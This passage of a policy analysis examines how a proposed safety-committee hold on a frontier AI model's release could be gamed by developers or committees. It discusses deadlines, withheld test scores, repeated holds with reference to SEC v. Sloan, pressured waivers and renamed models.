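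The panel may grant one extension of 21 days. The committee has to show that its original question is still open and name a test that could settle it within that time. The panel should normally grant the extension if the developer makes a major change to its explanation or its safeguards after 23 March, for the same reason that the FDA takes three months to review a late amendment.

In the worst case for a developer that meets its deadlines, the model goes on sale on 29 April, 44 days after its planned launch. That delay could use up almost all of a typical seven-week lead. A legislature that thought the delay too long could shorten the extension, but three weeks is already little time to repair a fault and test the repair.

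If a government agency imposed the hold, a judge would probably have to replace the panel because of the Supreme Court's rules on prior restraint in *Freedman*.

### Withholding data until the clock runs out

Suppose the testing team has its explanation ready on 20 March but sends it on 7 April, the day before the hold was due to end. The response is 15 days late under the timetable. The committee's answer is due on 14 April and the hold lasts until 23 April, so the developer gains nothing by waiting.

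The timetable does much less about data the committee doesn't know exist. If the team ran the hacking test five times and reported only two scores, the committee would have no reason to stop the clock. In the EU, the Commission can revoke a clearance that rests on incorrect information for which a company is responsible, and then decide the case again without a deadline. It can also fine a company up to 1% of its yearly revenue for false or misleading information.

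Those penalties would be too weak for a frontier model. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would face a maximum fine of $200 million, equal to ten days' delay at the $20 million a day used in the earlier calculations. If it expected the missing scores to delay its release by a month, it might hide them even if it was sure to be caught. Revoking permission would hurt it more, but only if it had kept the weights on its own machines. A larger fine, or personal liability for the person who signs the notice, would help. So would letting testers take results directly from the company's computers, though a determined manager could run the awkward tests elsewhere.

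A developer can also answer on time but bury the explanation in thousands of pages. The rules can require a short signed answer to the committee's question, with the rest attached. But if the answer depends on a complicated analysis, the committee may still need more than a week to check it and would have to use its extension.

### One hold after another

A committee that still distrusted the model on 8 April could impose a second hold over the same two scores, then a third. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once used repeated trading suspensions in a similar way. It can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without a hearing. In April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, whose shares were the focus of a police investigation into market manipulation, and it kept the suspension in place until May 1976 by issuing 37 consecutive orders. Samuel Sloan,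 who owned 13 of the shares, sued the SEC and argued the case himself.

In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sloan, holding that the agency could suspend trading for at most ten days for "any single set of circumstances", even if it found each time that the public still needed protection. The Court distinguished this from a case in which officials discovered a second, unrelated scheme. When the SEC claimed three separate reasons for its orders, the Court doubted that they were independent and pointed out that they would still leave 34 orders without a separate reason.

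The decision interprets one statute, so Congress could still expressly allow renewals, as the FRONTIER Act would. A court might apply the same reasoning to an AI law that allowed a 30-day hold but had no provision on renewals. When the ten days ended, the SEC could also use other powers. For example, it could ask a judge for an injunction or publish what it knew so that investors could decide for themselves. A safety committee could likewise publish its unresolved question when a hold expires.

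The timetable would bar a second hold on the same finding. It would also require the committee to raise in the first hold every concern it could have seen in the complete notice, so that it could not save one for a second hold in April. New evidence could justify a new hold, which would lapse after five days unless the panel confirmed it. Quick review matters because short orders can end before a court reviews them. The Supreme Court ruled for Sloan two years after the last suspension had ended, and a ruling that late would not restore a developer's planned launch.

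Testers who keep examining a frontier model will keep finding odd results, and each can honestly count as new, so they could still justify one hold after another. The panel could confirm most of these findings, which would give the committee something close to a veto, or reject most of them and risk dismissing a finding that reveals a real danger. A cap of, say, 90 days on all holds for one model would guarantee that the holds end, but a danger discovered on day 89 would reach the public unless the board or a court acted within a day.

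### A waiver that isn't voluntary

Companies granted the European Commission extensions in all five of the in-depth reviews that ended in 2024, and Dechert puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when it describes them. A company that refuses can face a decision from a reviewer who is not yet satisfied. Inside an AI company, the pressure is more likely to come from management. On 25 March the chief executive might tell the committee that the team's explanation looks good, that a rival is about to launch, and that the members could help everyone by waiving the rest of the hold. If the company decides whether those members keep their seats, their signatures are weak evidence that they waived it freely.

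The timetable would not allow waivers. The committee could end a hold early only by answering its own question in writing and sending the panel a copy. Any two members could ask the panel for an extension, even if the majority wanted the hold to lapse. A developer could not agree to extend a hold, because a committee might otherwise threaten it with a damaging report unless it accepted another month.

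Members under pressure can still give in without signing a waiver. On 30 March they could write that the two scores differ by chance and lift the hold without asking the panel. The panel could review every early release, but that would delay developers whose answers were sound. It could instead check a random sample afterwards and publish the bad answers. This would put the members' reputations at some risk, but the model would already be on sale, and no procedure can do much if all the members want to please the chief executive.

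A developer can also postpone its own launch at any time. If the committee's chair privately asks for two more weeks and the developer agrees, outsiders can't tell whether the developer was persuaded or threatened.

### A new name for the same model

The developer could exploit the rule against repeated holds. On 16 March it could withdraw its notice, train the model for one more day, and submit it under a new name. If the law treats the result as a new model, the old hold no longer applies. If the law also bars a second hold on the same finding, the committee may be unable to stop the new version.

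A hold should therefore be tied to the committee's question and cover any version built from the same weights, whatever its name. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to modified models. Withdrawing the notice should not end the hold either, just as a company can't end an in-depth EU review without abandoning its deal.

The harder problem is deciding when a changed model is different enough to need a fresh start. The FDA makes a comparable decision about some drug applications that rely partly on other companies' research. The applicant may not amend such an application to cover a different drug. A drug is different if, for example, it has a new active ingredient or a change in its inactive ingredients that requires a separate clinical study, but a new strength of the same drug is allowed (eCFR). The FDA rule stops applicants from adding a new product to an old application, whereas a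 hold has to stop developers from refiling an old model as a new one. The question of whether a change requires new evidence still applies to models. The altered model would stay on hold until the developer reran the hacking test on it and showed that the scores no longer conflicted.

The committee has to follow the same definition. If the renamed version counts as the same model, the committee keeps its hold but does not get another 30 days, so the hold on both versions ends on 8 April unless the panel grants the extension. Without that limit, a committee could delay a whole family of models by treating each small update as a new case.

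A developer could still avoid the hold without reusing the weights. If the new model's hacking skill comes largely from the software tools around it, the developer could connect those tools to last year's model, which is already on sale, and call the change a routine update. The committee might never receive a notice. Requiring notice of every tool change would slow ordinary improvements. The rule could cover only dangerous changes, but identifying them would depend on tests the developer may not have run.

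Once the hold expires, the developer could also train the model further and release a stronger version that the review never covered. Expiry should therefore allow the release of only those versions that the committee had a chance to examine. Even then, the developer could release an examined version on 9 April and strengthen it a week later through a series of updates, each too small to require a notice.
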